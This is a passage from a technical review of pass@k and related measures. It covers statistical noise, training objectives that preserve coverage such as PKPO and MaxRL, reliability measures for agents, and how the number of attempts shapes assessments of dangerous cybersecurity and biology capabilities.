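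### How noisy the scores are at large k

Yue and colleagues drew only as many samples as the largest k they reported, usually 128, 256 or 1,024, so their estimate at that k is either 0 or 1 for each problem. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, its true pass@256 is 0.54. An estimate of that value from 256 samples has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with about 0.21 from 1,024 samples.

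Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for this noise. For one problem with success rate p, the variance of the pass@k estimate is

Σ P(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], with r running from 1 to k,

where P(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k samples have exactly r samples in common. If n equals k, the two sets are always identical and the formula gives the variance of a coin toss. As n grows, the sets overlap less and the variance falls.

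Researchers don't know p, so they usually put the observed success rate into the formula. If a model never solves a problem, the formula gives an error of zero, so error bars can be too narrow for the hardest problems.

On a small test, a few such problems can decide the comparison. Each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, so the four that only Yue and colleagues' base model solved put it 13 points ahead. If each of the four had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, the same model would have solved all four one time in eight. Their larger test, with 821 new problems, is much stronger evidence. Pass@256 fell by about 43 problems over the whole training run, and chance would typically have produced a difference of only about 20 even if every problem had been a coin toss for both models.

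Drawing more samples per problem doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few problems. If a model can solve 70% of all problems of some kind, its score on 30 of them chosen at random will typically be off by about 8 points, even with unlimited attempts. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulated test of 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate, but the correct figure, which accounts for differences between tasks, is 0.073.

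They also compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks. Average pass@1 rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points, depending on the type of business. At k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference included zero. They interpret this as greater reliability without much greater coverage, but the result is also compatible with a small gain or loss in coverage.

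*Don't Pass@k* proposes a Bayesian approach. It starts with a prior, which is an assumption about how likely different success rates are before any testing, and combines it with the observed results to get a range of plausible success rates. This avoids treating a problem as impossible just because a model has never solved it.

The choice of prior can matter a great deal. Suppose a model fails a problem 256 times in a row. Under a uniform prior on its success rate p, the chance that another 256 attempts would include a success is about 50%. Under a prior proportional to p^(−0.9), which puts far more weight on rates near zero, the chance is about 7%. The second prior seems more realistic for hard test sets, because real success rates often cluster near zero. *Don't Pass@k* asks researchers to document their priors and report the resulting intervals.

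Better statistics can't correct for test problems that a model has already seen. For example, the overlap between Olmo 3's tuning data and some of the tests may have favored the tuned models. A base model can also benefit if its pretraining data included the answers. It may recall a memorized answer only occasionally, which would raise its pass@k at large k much more than its pass@1.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

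1. Choose several hundred problems that are newer than both models' training data and have answers that are hard to guess.
2. Test each model with and without worked examples in the prompt. Report how often the checker rejects an answer because of its format.
3. Find the best temperature and top-p for each model at each k, using a separate set of problems. Orly and colleagues' results suggest that the two sets don't need to match closely in difficulty.
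4. Draw the same number of samples from both models, ideally at least four times the largest k.
5. Count the problems that each model solves and the other doesn't, and give an interval for the difference in pass@k. Draw a second batch from the starting model to see how many problems change by chance.
6. Publish the number of correct answers to each problem, so that others can recalculate the scores for other values of k or with a different prior.

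## Whether the loss can be avoided

Pass@1 and pass@k can rise together, since a model that became more likely to solve every problem would score higher on both. Some researchers therefore blame the loss on the training objective and expect a better objective to remove it. Others think part of the loss will remain, because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change that helps with one can hurt another.

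### Training on pass@k itself

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the objective fastest. If the objective is pass@k on a single problem, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chain rule gives

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p.

Since p is the problem's pass@1, both objectives push the model in the same direction on any one problem, but they weight problems differently. Ordinary training gives every problem a weight of 1. With k = 64, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 gets a weight of about 34, while one with a success rate of 0.5 gets about 7 × 10^−18, because a model that is right half the time will almost certainly solve the problem within 64 attempts. The weights vary less with k = 8. Problems with a success rate below about 0.26 then count for more than in ordinary training, and the rest count for less.

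Training has to estimate this gradient from a limited batch of answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does so by changing the reward for each answer. In the version of the method (PKPO) used to train language models, a correct answer's reward is the fraction of all groups of k answers in which it is the only correct one. Suppose a model writes ten answers and k is 5, which allows 252 groups. A single correct answer appears in 126 of them, so its reward is 0.5. If two answers are correct, each is the only correct one in 70 groups and gets 0.28. With five correct answers, each gets 0.02. With seven or more, they get nothing, because every group of five then contains at least two correct answers.

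Walder and Karkhanis trained three models with 16 answers per problem. The table shows results in percent for the two larger models, comparing ordinary training with PKPO at k = 8. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract puzzles, and the problems used here are an easy subset of it.

| Test | Model | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, PKPO | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, PKPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma2-9B | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
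| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| HumanEval | Gemma2-9B | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemma2-9B | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, PKPO raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. On the puzzles, it greatly raised both scores, because ordinary training had made little progress. Over the whole training run, Gemma found a correct answer to only 12% of its training puzzles with ordinary training, compared with 84% with PKPO.

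The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If all scores come from the same answers, each extra attempt can add no more than the one before, but for the ordinary Llama model on HumanEval, the second attempt adds 0.07 points and the next two together add 1.77. The general pattern is consistent enough across models and tests that this anomaly probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

The loss in pass@1 also seems avoidable. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested, up to 16. It had apparently found more solutions early in training and then learned to produce them reliably.

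Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, report no loss of pass@1 even without such a switch. Their method puts a model's answers into groups of k and rewards every answer in a group if any of them is correct. Forming the groups at random added noise, so they calculated the average over all possible groups instead. The method raised pass@k in models that had already been through ordinary RLVR, while pass@1 stayed the same or rose slightly. After further training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of logic puzzles.

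One possible reason for the difference from PKPO is that Chen, Qin and colleagues divide each group's reward by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. This gives easier problems more relative weight in the update. At k = 8, the plain pass@k gradient gives a problem with a 1% success rate about 119 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. The division lowers that ratio to about 28. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used different models and data.

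### Maximum likelihood

Anyone who trains on pass@k has to choose a k, and a large one makes training ignore problems that the model solves fairly often. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that covers every k at once, the average logarithm of the success rate. This is what ordinary classifiers maximize when they learn to assign a high probability to the right label. For one problem,

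log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, with k running from 1 to infinity.

Each (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, so taking the gradient of every term gives

gradient of log p = Σ (1/k) × gradient of pass@k.

The new objective therefore combines the gradients of pass@k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each weighted by 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps about as many terms as it samples answers per problem. With T terms, a problem's weight is (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.

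The table shows how much weight different objectives give to a hard, a medium and an easy problem.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Pass@16 | 13.8 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Full log p | 100 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

MaxRL and pass@16 give the hard problem nearly the same weight, but pass@16 gives the medium one almost none. MaxRL still gives the medium problem weight because its sum includes pass@1 and other small values of k. GRPO's weight rises again on very easy problems, reaching 10 at a success rate of 0.99. The paper conjectures that this contributes to falling pass@k when the training data contain many such problems. That would fit the earlier finding that training on easy problems lowered pass@128.

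Implementing MaxRL takes a one-line change to GRPO. Both methods subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation and MaxRL divides by the average. If one answer in 16 is correct, GRPO gives it a score of 3.9 and MaxRL gives it 15. If eight are correct, both methods give each of them a score of 1.

The paper compares MaxRL with GRPO and with PKPO at k = 16 on two small tasks. In the first, a 3-million-parameter model learns to navigate mazes from a practically unlimited supply of new ones. In the second, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct trains for 50 passes over GSM8K's grade-school problems. Scores are in percent.

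| Task | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 (k = 256) |
| Mazes | PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.9 (k = 256) |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 94.3 (k = 256) |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 | 48.8 (k = 1,024) |
| GSM8K | PKPO | 30.7 | 53.6 | 67.2 | 75.9 (k = 1,024) |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 83.4 (k = 1,024) |

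MaxRL leads at every k, even on pass@16, which PKPO directly optimizes. On GSM8K the gap between them is 2.5 points at k = 1 and 7.5 at k = 1,024. But GRPO reached its best pass@1 on GSM8K after about ten passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. A developer with a small compute budget might stop before then and prefer GRPO.

The larger tests used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. At large k, GRPO showed the familiar decline, while MaxRL beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight comparisons. MaxRL could reach GRPO's coverage with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples. PKPO, trained on the 4B model at k = 4, 8 and 16, roughly matched MaxRL on some tests but trailed it at every k on the two hardest, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME.

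The comparison between GRPO and MaxRL is the best evidence that the objective causes the loss. The runs used the same starting model, data and number of steps, and neither used a KL penalty, but only GRPO markedly reduced pass@k at large k.

Users who cannot check answers would also get some of the gain. With a majority vote over thousands of samples, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14% on BeyondAIME after MaxRL, compared with 7% after GRPO. The improvement was much smaller on other tests. The MaxRL version solved one more problem out of 30 on each of two AIME tests and scored less than two points higher on MATH-500 and Minerva.

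### Keeping variety in preference tuning

MaxRL needs a reward that is either right or wrong. PKPO also works with graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, but Walder and Karkhanis tested it only with automatic checks, not with preferences. For preference tuning, one proposal is to change the KL penalty, which Slocum and colleagues split into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀).

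The entropy H(π) is larger when the model spreads its probability over more answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is larger when the model gives answers that its starting model would have found unlikely. The usual penalty charges for both at the same price, β. Soft Preference Learning, the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, α, and trains the model to maximize

average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀).

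At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under ordinary DPO, raised to the power β/α. If α is twice β, the odds between any two answers are the square root of their odds under DPO.

In the earlier two-route example, DPO with β = 0.1 made route A about 135 times as likely as route B. Setting α to 0.2 reduces that ratio to about 12. Pass@1 is then 0.584, compared with 0.599 under DPO and 0.540 before tuning, so about a quarter of DPO's gain is lost. Pass@64 rises from 0.751 under DPO to 0.998, which recovers nearly all of the loss at k = 64.

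Raising the sampling temperature after training would do the same in this example, because the model makes only one choice. Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, and a higher temperature makes errors more likely at each one. Slocum and colleagues give examples of stories that degenerate into fragments of code when sampled from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4. Their method evens out the probabilities of whole answers rather than single tokens, so a garbled answer stays less likely than a good one.

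They tested it on Mistral-7B with 128 samples for each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it beat standard DPO by 10% at 128 samples and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. But standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. More entropy also lowered the score for a single attempt, though the method offers a better tradeoff than raising the temperature.

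Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the penalty in the same way and found that less entropy often works better. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the usual entropy weight by a factor, also called α. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and lower values make the model's outputs less varied. On HumanEval, a factor of 0.95 raised average accuracy from 28.8% to 30.7%. On GSM8K, a factor of 0.9 raised it from 26.4% to 28.8%, although repeated runs varied by about two points. Values below 1 generally improved pass@k on GSM8K as well. Extra entropy helped only on HumanEval with more than 100 samples, at a factor of 1.1.

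Both groups started from Mistral-7B models fine-tuned on the same conversations and used the same preference data, so their disagreement over GSM8K is surprising. This may partly be because Slocum and colleagues saw a benefit only on hard problems, which an average over the whole test can hide. Omura and colleagues also varied the temperature. Standard DPO usually had its best pass@k at a temperature of about 0.5, while the model trained with a factor of 0.8 did best at 1 when k was large. A 7-billion-parameter model makes many avoidable arithmetic mistakes, and sharpening its distribution, whether by lowering the temperature or by training with the factor of 0.8, removes some of them.

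Another option is to keep the objective but choose preference pairs differently. DPO usually pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead sample a pool of answers, then use the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most typical bad answer as the rejected one. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chose the name Astrid for more than 10% of the characters they asked it to invent. Their method made the attributes of invented characters up to 45.6% more varied than DPO did, with similar or better quality.

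The published gains in character invention and story writing, such as more varied names, don't show whether the method improves pass@k. It plausibly could if correctness decided which answers were good, since each pair would then favor a rare correct solution over a common mistake.

### Holding on to what the model could already do

Another approach is to stop training from discarding solutions the model already had. The usual KL penalty is weak at this because it averages over the tuned model's answers, which no longer include the solutions it has dropped. Suppose a model starts with two solutions at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training cuts the rarer one to 0.001, the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.100. If training cuts it to one in a million, or removes it entirely, the penalty is still only 0.105.

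Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the starting model's answers, makes the penalties for the same two cuts 0.37 and 1.06, and the penalty keeps growing as the solution gets rarer. Researchers call such a penalty mass-covering. DPH-RL, a method presented at ICLR 2026, uses penalties of this kind in RLVR, and its developers report gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. A possible drawback is that the penalty also protects the starting model's mistakes. Omura and colleagues cite earlier work in which the usual, mode-seeking kind of penalty often performed better.

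Dang and colleagues found a remedy for overconfidence after SFT that requires no new training. They average the parameters of an early checkpoint and a late one, a technique known as WiSE-FT. In their experiments with small models, the averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint.

Dang and colleagues explain this with the upper limit on pass@k given earlier, which depends on the bias (how far the average success rate falls short of 1) and the variance of success rates across problems. Long SFT reduces the bias but increases the variance. With an average success rate of 0.5, cutting the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 raises the limit on pass@4 from 0.83 to 0.92. They found that changing the temperature lowers one of these quantities but raises the other, whereas averaging the weights can lower both.

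### Why part of the trade-off may remain

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training on pass@k can lower pass@1 even though the two gradients agree on every single problem. In their terms, two problems show the negative interference described earlier if their gradients point in opposing directions. For each problem, they define an agreement score, which is positive if improving on that problem also raises average pass@1 and negative if it lowers it. An update on pass@k works against pass@1 if the average of

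weight × agreement

over all problems is below zero, where the weight is the k(1 − p)^(k−1) from before.

Suppose 90% of the problems have a success rate of 0.5 and an agreement of 1, while the other 10% have a success rate of 0.01 and an agreement of −2. With equal weights, the average agreement is 0.7, so ordinary training raises pass@1. The weighted average for pass@k is 0.50 at k = 2, −0.33 at k = 4 and −1.44 at k = 8. From k = 4 onward, a small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. If the hard problems had a positive agreement, this could not happen at any k.

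The same arithmetic applies to any method that favors hard problems. In this example, MaxRL with T = 16 gives an average of about −1.2, and even GRPO's average is slightly negative. MaxRL is therefore also susceptible to interference, and its good results suggest that the interference was mild on those data or that giving medium problems a reasonable weight was enough to outweigh it.

Barakat and colleagues looked for interference in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 86 hard and 464 easy MATH problems. Most of the hard problems had negative agreement scores, and applying the pass@k weights changed the average score from positive to negative. But they left out problems with success rates between 10% and 85%, so the contrast was sharper than it would be in normal training.

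Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 five times, with different samples of 2,000 problems, and tested it on 500 others. Over 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients for pass@8 and pass@1 started out almost unrelated and came to point in partly opposite directions. The model therefore got worse at single attempts, whereas the lower pass@1 scores in the PKPO table could in principle mean only that those models had improved less than they would have with ordinary training.

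Interference also helps explain why PKPO raised both scores on the ARC puzzles. When a model succeeds on only 2% or 3% of attempts, there are few easy problems on which an update could make it worse. The risk is greatest when a model already does well on most problems and training focuses on the rest.

Yu, who accepts pass@k as a diagnostic but not as a training objective, also points out that its learning signal vanishes on the problems where the model most needs to explore. The pass@k gradient is the gradient of the success rate p multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). This weight can't exceed k, and the gradient of p shrinks as p approaches zero. If a single parameter controls the log-odds of success, the gradient of p is p(1 − p). At k = 64, the pass@k gradient is about 0.34 for a success rate of 0.01 but only 0.006 for a success rate of 0.0001.

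In theory, maximum likelihood solves this, because dividing the gradient by p cancels the shrinkage. In practice, MaxRL, like GRPO, gets no training signal from a problem when all the sampled answers are wrong, so rarely solved problems need more samples, easier practice problems or a few solutions from a teacher.

### What has worked, and on which models

| Method | Models | Compared with | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
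|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKPO on MATH and code | Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Lower | Higher |
| PKPO on ARC puzzles | Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Higher | Higher |
| Pass@k Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training on pass@1 | Same or higher | Higher |
| MaxRL | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | Same or higher | Higher in most tests |
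| Soft Preference Learning | Mistral-7B | DPO | Lower | Higher on hard problems |
| H-DPO, less entropy | Mistral-7B | DPO | Higher | Higher on GSM8K |
| Weight averaging | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Late SFT checkpoint | Higher | Higher |

The models in the table have at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Larger models might have less interference between skills because they have more capacity to represent them separately, but these experiments don't test that. The experiments also cover mostly mathematics, short programs and puzzles. A training run for a commercial model mixes such tasks with conversation, safety and long agent sessions, so its updates can conflict in many more ways.

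The remedies for preference tuning are the least tested. Soft Preference Learning and H-DPO have results at 100 samples or more, but mainly for one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. It is also unclear whether they would still affect pass@k after RLVR. A developer could test this by tuning one SFT checkpoint with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, then giving both versions the same RLVR, once with GRPO and once with MaxRL. If the choice of preference method made no difference to the final pass@k, developers could concentrate on the reinforcement learning stage.

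## Which measure to use for deployment and for assessing risk

Whether a higher pass@64 matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who reads one answer and acts on it gains nothing from the other 63, while a program that can test all 64 may gain a lot. An agent that handles refunds all day has to get every one right, and neither pass@1 nor pass@64 measures that directly.

### Any success or every success

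Milletarì and Kundu treat pass@1 as the central measure when a user sees only one answer. Measuring pass@1 well still takes repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers on agents report only pass@1, too often from a single run. If an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, its score from one run will typically be off by 5 percentage points, and averaging four runs halves that error.

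Pass^k is the natural measure for an agent that must succeed every time. It is the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, which is p^k for a task with success rate p. A test set's score is the average of p^k over its tasks. Milletarì and Kundu credit the measure to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers.

| Success rate (p) | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
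|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.168 |
| 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.663 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.923 |

Pass@8 is nearly the same for these agents, though few businesses would accept the first two. Tuning that raises the success rate from 0.80 to 0.95 barely changes pass@8 but nearly quadruples pass^8. A developer deploying an agent may want tuning to concentrate probability on one dependable solution.

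But an average success rate can rise while performance on some tasks gets worse. The 507 business tasks that Milletarì and Kundu analyzed come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gives an agent 20 attempts at each. An attempt counts only if it makes all the required changes to the database and no others. On the 104 banking tasks, reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's average success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%, yet the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls must be due to chance, but a bank would want to know which ones reflect a real decline.

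Estimating pass^k reliably can take many more than k attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied, but ten trials are too few to support that reading. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten, 100%. If the true success rate is 0.8, pass^8 is 17%, but the estimates average 17% only over many repeated experiments.

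Raising the observed rate to the eighth power looks steadier but is biased upward. With ten trials and a true rate of 0.8, it averages about 29%, while the true value is about 17%.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent, such as those that serve customers. Brooker (2026), an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, is more critical of pass@k in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. Brooker notes that a 20-sided die has a pass@100 of 99.4% if success means rolling one particular number, and that people who see an agent work once in ten tries conclude that it is bad. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no person in the loop. Given these exceptions, the two positions are close, and they differ mostly on how often real work meets the conditions.

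### Both measures on the same agents

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@1 and pass@8 for nine models on 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Each model attempted each task eight times. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent. The last column is pass@1 divided by pass@8. Because there were exactly eight attempts, this is approximately the model's average success rate on the tasks it solved at least once.

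| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Success rate on tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 47 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 1.9 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 28 |

Each of the three measures has a different leader, but the leads are too small to mean much. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on pass^8 is about one task. The gap between the measures is more informative. Claude Fable 5 failed all eight attempts on about 80% of the tasks and about half of its attempts on the rest. If it had a 9.5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@8 would be 55% and its pass^8 practically zero.

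Grading errors can also inflate pass@k when a checker accepts wrong answers, and lower pass^k when it rejects correct ones. In *APEX-Accounting*, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, typically about ten. It recognized 97.4% of the criteria that human experts said an answer had met. If its errors were independent, it would pass a perfect answer to a ten-criterion task 77% of the time, and a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 12% on that task. The real effect is probably smaller, because a judge that misreads a criterion once may well misread it again, but it could still account for some of the very low pass^8 scores.

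When attempts receive a graded score, the pass mark can also affect how agents rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026) normally sets it at 0.75. Raising it to 0.90 changed the agents' ranking on pass^3 considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two rankings.

The two measures can also be equal. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3 on one group of tasks. So it solved each of those tasks either every time or never, and retrying would not have helped. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

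### Test cases are not attempts

In the pass@k formula, n must be the number of complete attempts at a task. *Beyond Pass@k* (the paper on coding agents, not the one of the same title that proposes Cover@τ) describes the mistake of setting n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that a single program passes.

If an agent writes one program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, the formula gives a "pass@5" of 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. For a program that passes 2 of 5 tests, it gives exactly 1. Both programs pass 40% of their tests and both fail the task. The formula has calculated the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes, which isn't useful. On simulated agents, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, where the correct calculation gave 0 to 0.125.

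The paper calls this current practice but demonstrates the error only in its own benchmark, so it is hard to tell how common the error is. It also calls its corrected score "reliability@k", although the score is ordinary pass@k. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would have a "reliability@5" of 0.92.

A less obvious misuse of the pass@k formula is applying it to an agent that learns from its failures. If each attempt uses notes from the last one, the attempts are not independent, so the formula does not apply. The evaluator then has to count directly how many tasks the agent solved within k tries.

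### When one success in many tries is dangerous

Rare successes matter when evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal can use an unreliable model if failed attempts have no consequences. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that the choice of measure should depend on whether an attacker can start again. They use pass@k when the attacker is studying a copy of a program on their own computer and can reset it after every failure. For attacks on a live system, which may lock accounts or block the attacker after a failed attempt, they use pass@1. Attackers in cybersecurity also usually know at once whether an attempt has worked, so they avoid the problem of picking out the correct answer from many samples, which limits the usefulness of pass@k for ordinary users.

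Real situations can fall between these two cases. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure exposes the attacker and ends the campaign with probability d. An attempt ends the campaign in success with probability p and in exposure with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If every failure leads to exposure, d is 1 and the result is p, which is pass@1. If no failure does, d is 0 and the result is 1, the limit of pass@k as k grows. For a model with a success rate of 0.5%, the chance of eventual success is 83% when one failure in 1,000 leads to exposure, 33% when one in 100 does, and 5% when one in ten does. An assessment that gives only pass@k leaves out d, which matters as much as the model's ability.

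Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) faced this question in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They tested it on security puzzles like those in professional competitions. From a curve fitted to its scores, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a pass@k of 75%. They thought well-funded groups searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

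The figure of 367 is much less certain than it looks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) advises treating any forecast beyond the number of attempts made as dependent on the chosen curve. For example, a puzzle that the model solves 0.5% of the time will usually look the same after 12 attempts as an impossible one, because the model has a 94% chance of failing all 12. In 367 attempts, it would have an 84% chance of solving the first puzzle at least once and no chance of solving the second. Testing more puzzles would make the average more precise, but only more attempts per puzzle can distinguish these two cases.

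### How many tries published assessments allow

Wei and colleagues list the number of attempts behind several cybersecurity results. The table's last column shows the score a task with a 5% success rate would get under each rule.

| Assessment | k | Expected score at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US AI safety institutes on OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 10 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 12 | 0.46 |
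| OpenAI on gpt-oss (2025), from Wallace and colleagues | 12 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 30 | 0.79 |

The same ability would look almost twice as great in the last row as in the first. The o3 figures also come from only 16 runs per task. One success in 16 runs gives an estimated pass@12 of 0.75, and two give 0.95, so one lucky run can noticeably change the score on a small test.

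For biology, Wallace and colleagues did not count a question as solved just because one of several answers was right. They tried majority voting on one multiple-choice test, and it didn't improve the score. Treating biology differently seems sensible, because a person who lacks the expertise to answer a question about laboratory work usually can't tell which of 12 answers is correct. Checking them in a laboratory would be slow and expensive.

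The Decoder reports that in 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a new version of Claude Mythos solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved it. A count like this is more useful than any single score because readers can calculate whichever measure they need from it. Three successes in ten give an estimated pass@1 of 0.30, a pass@3 of 0.71 and a pass^3 of 0.01. In a separate test of whether models can exploit software flaws, Anthropic ran three trials in each of two conditions, one of which added prompts encouraging a model that stopped early to use its remaining turns. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, three trials will all fail 73% of the time.

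Wei and colleagues want assessors to go further by raising k until the score stops improving and showing that it has. Their experiments suggest that even this would understate the risk. They gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 36 security puzzles written for high school students. The agent solved more puzzles when it could revise its own instructions after each failure than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Within a budget of eight GPU hours, or less than $36, the best methods raised the agent's score by more than 40% from its single-attempt score of 0.58.

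Pass@k bounds only what someone could achieve by picking among k independent attempts from one model in one setup. *Claw-Eval* describes it as an upper bound on performance, and people who want a cautious assessment often use it that way. But an attacker can change the setup, so pass@k can underestimate the risk from some attackers. In many cases it exaggerates the practical risk from others, because it ignores the consequences of failed attempts and the difficulty of recognizing success.

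### What further training could bring out

Someone with access to a model's weights can also train it further. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k describes sampling from the model as it is now, and doesn't limit what the model could do after training. They are right about this, as Qu's experiment showed with a model that improved from a pass@64 of zero. Their further claim that pass@k doesn't predict what the model could do after training is too strong, given the evidence that pass@64 can forecast gains from reinforcement learning.

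Tuning can widen this gap. A tuned model may have stopped using approaches that it can still carry out, as the Countdown model did. If tuning has reduced the success rate on a dangerous task to 0.05%, 100 attempts will include a success only about 5% of the time. Modest further training might make the successful approach common again.

One way to look for such losses is to test the base model with worked examples in its prompt. If the base model solves tasks at k = 256 that the tuned model does not, the tuned model's score is a poor guide to what someone could make its weights do. This test matters most when the developer releases weights, because outsiders who can use the model only through the developer's service cannot sample from the base model.

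Fine-tuning the tuned model is a more direct test. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because the model became more willing to answer and better at using a web browser. Scores on the professional security puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and other methods added no more than four points.

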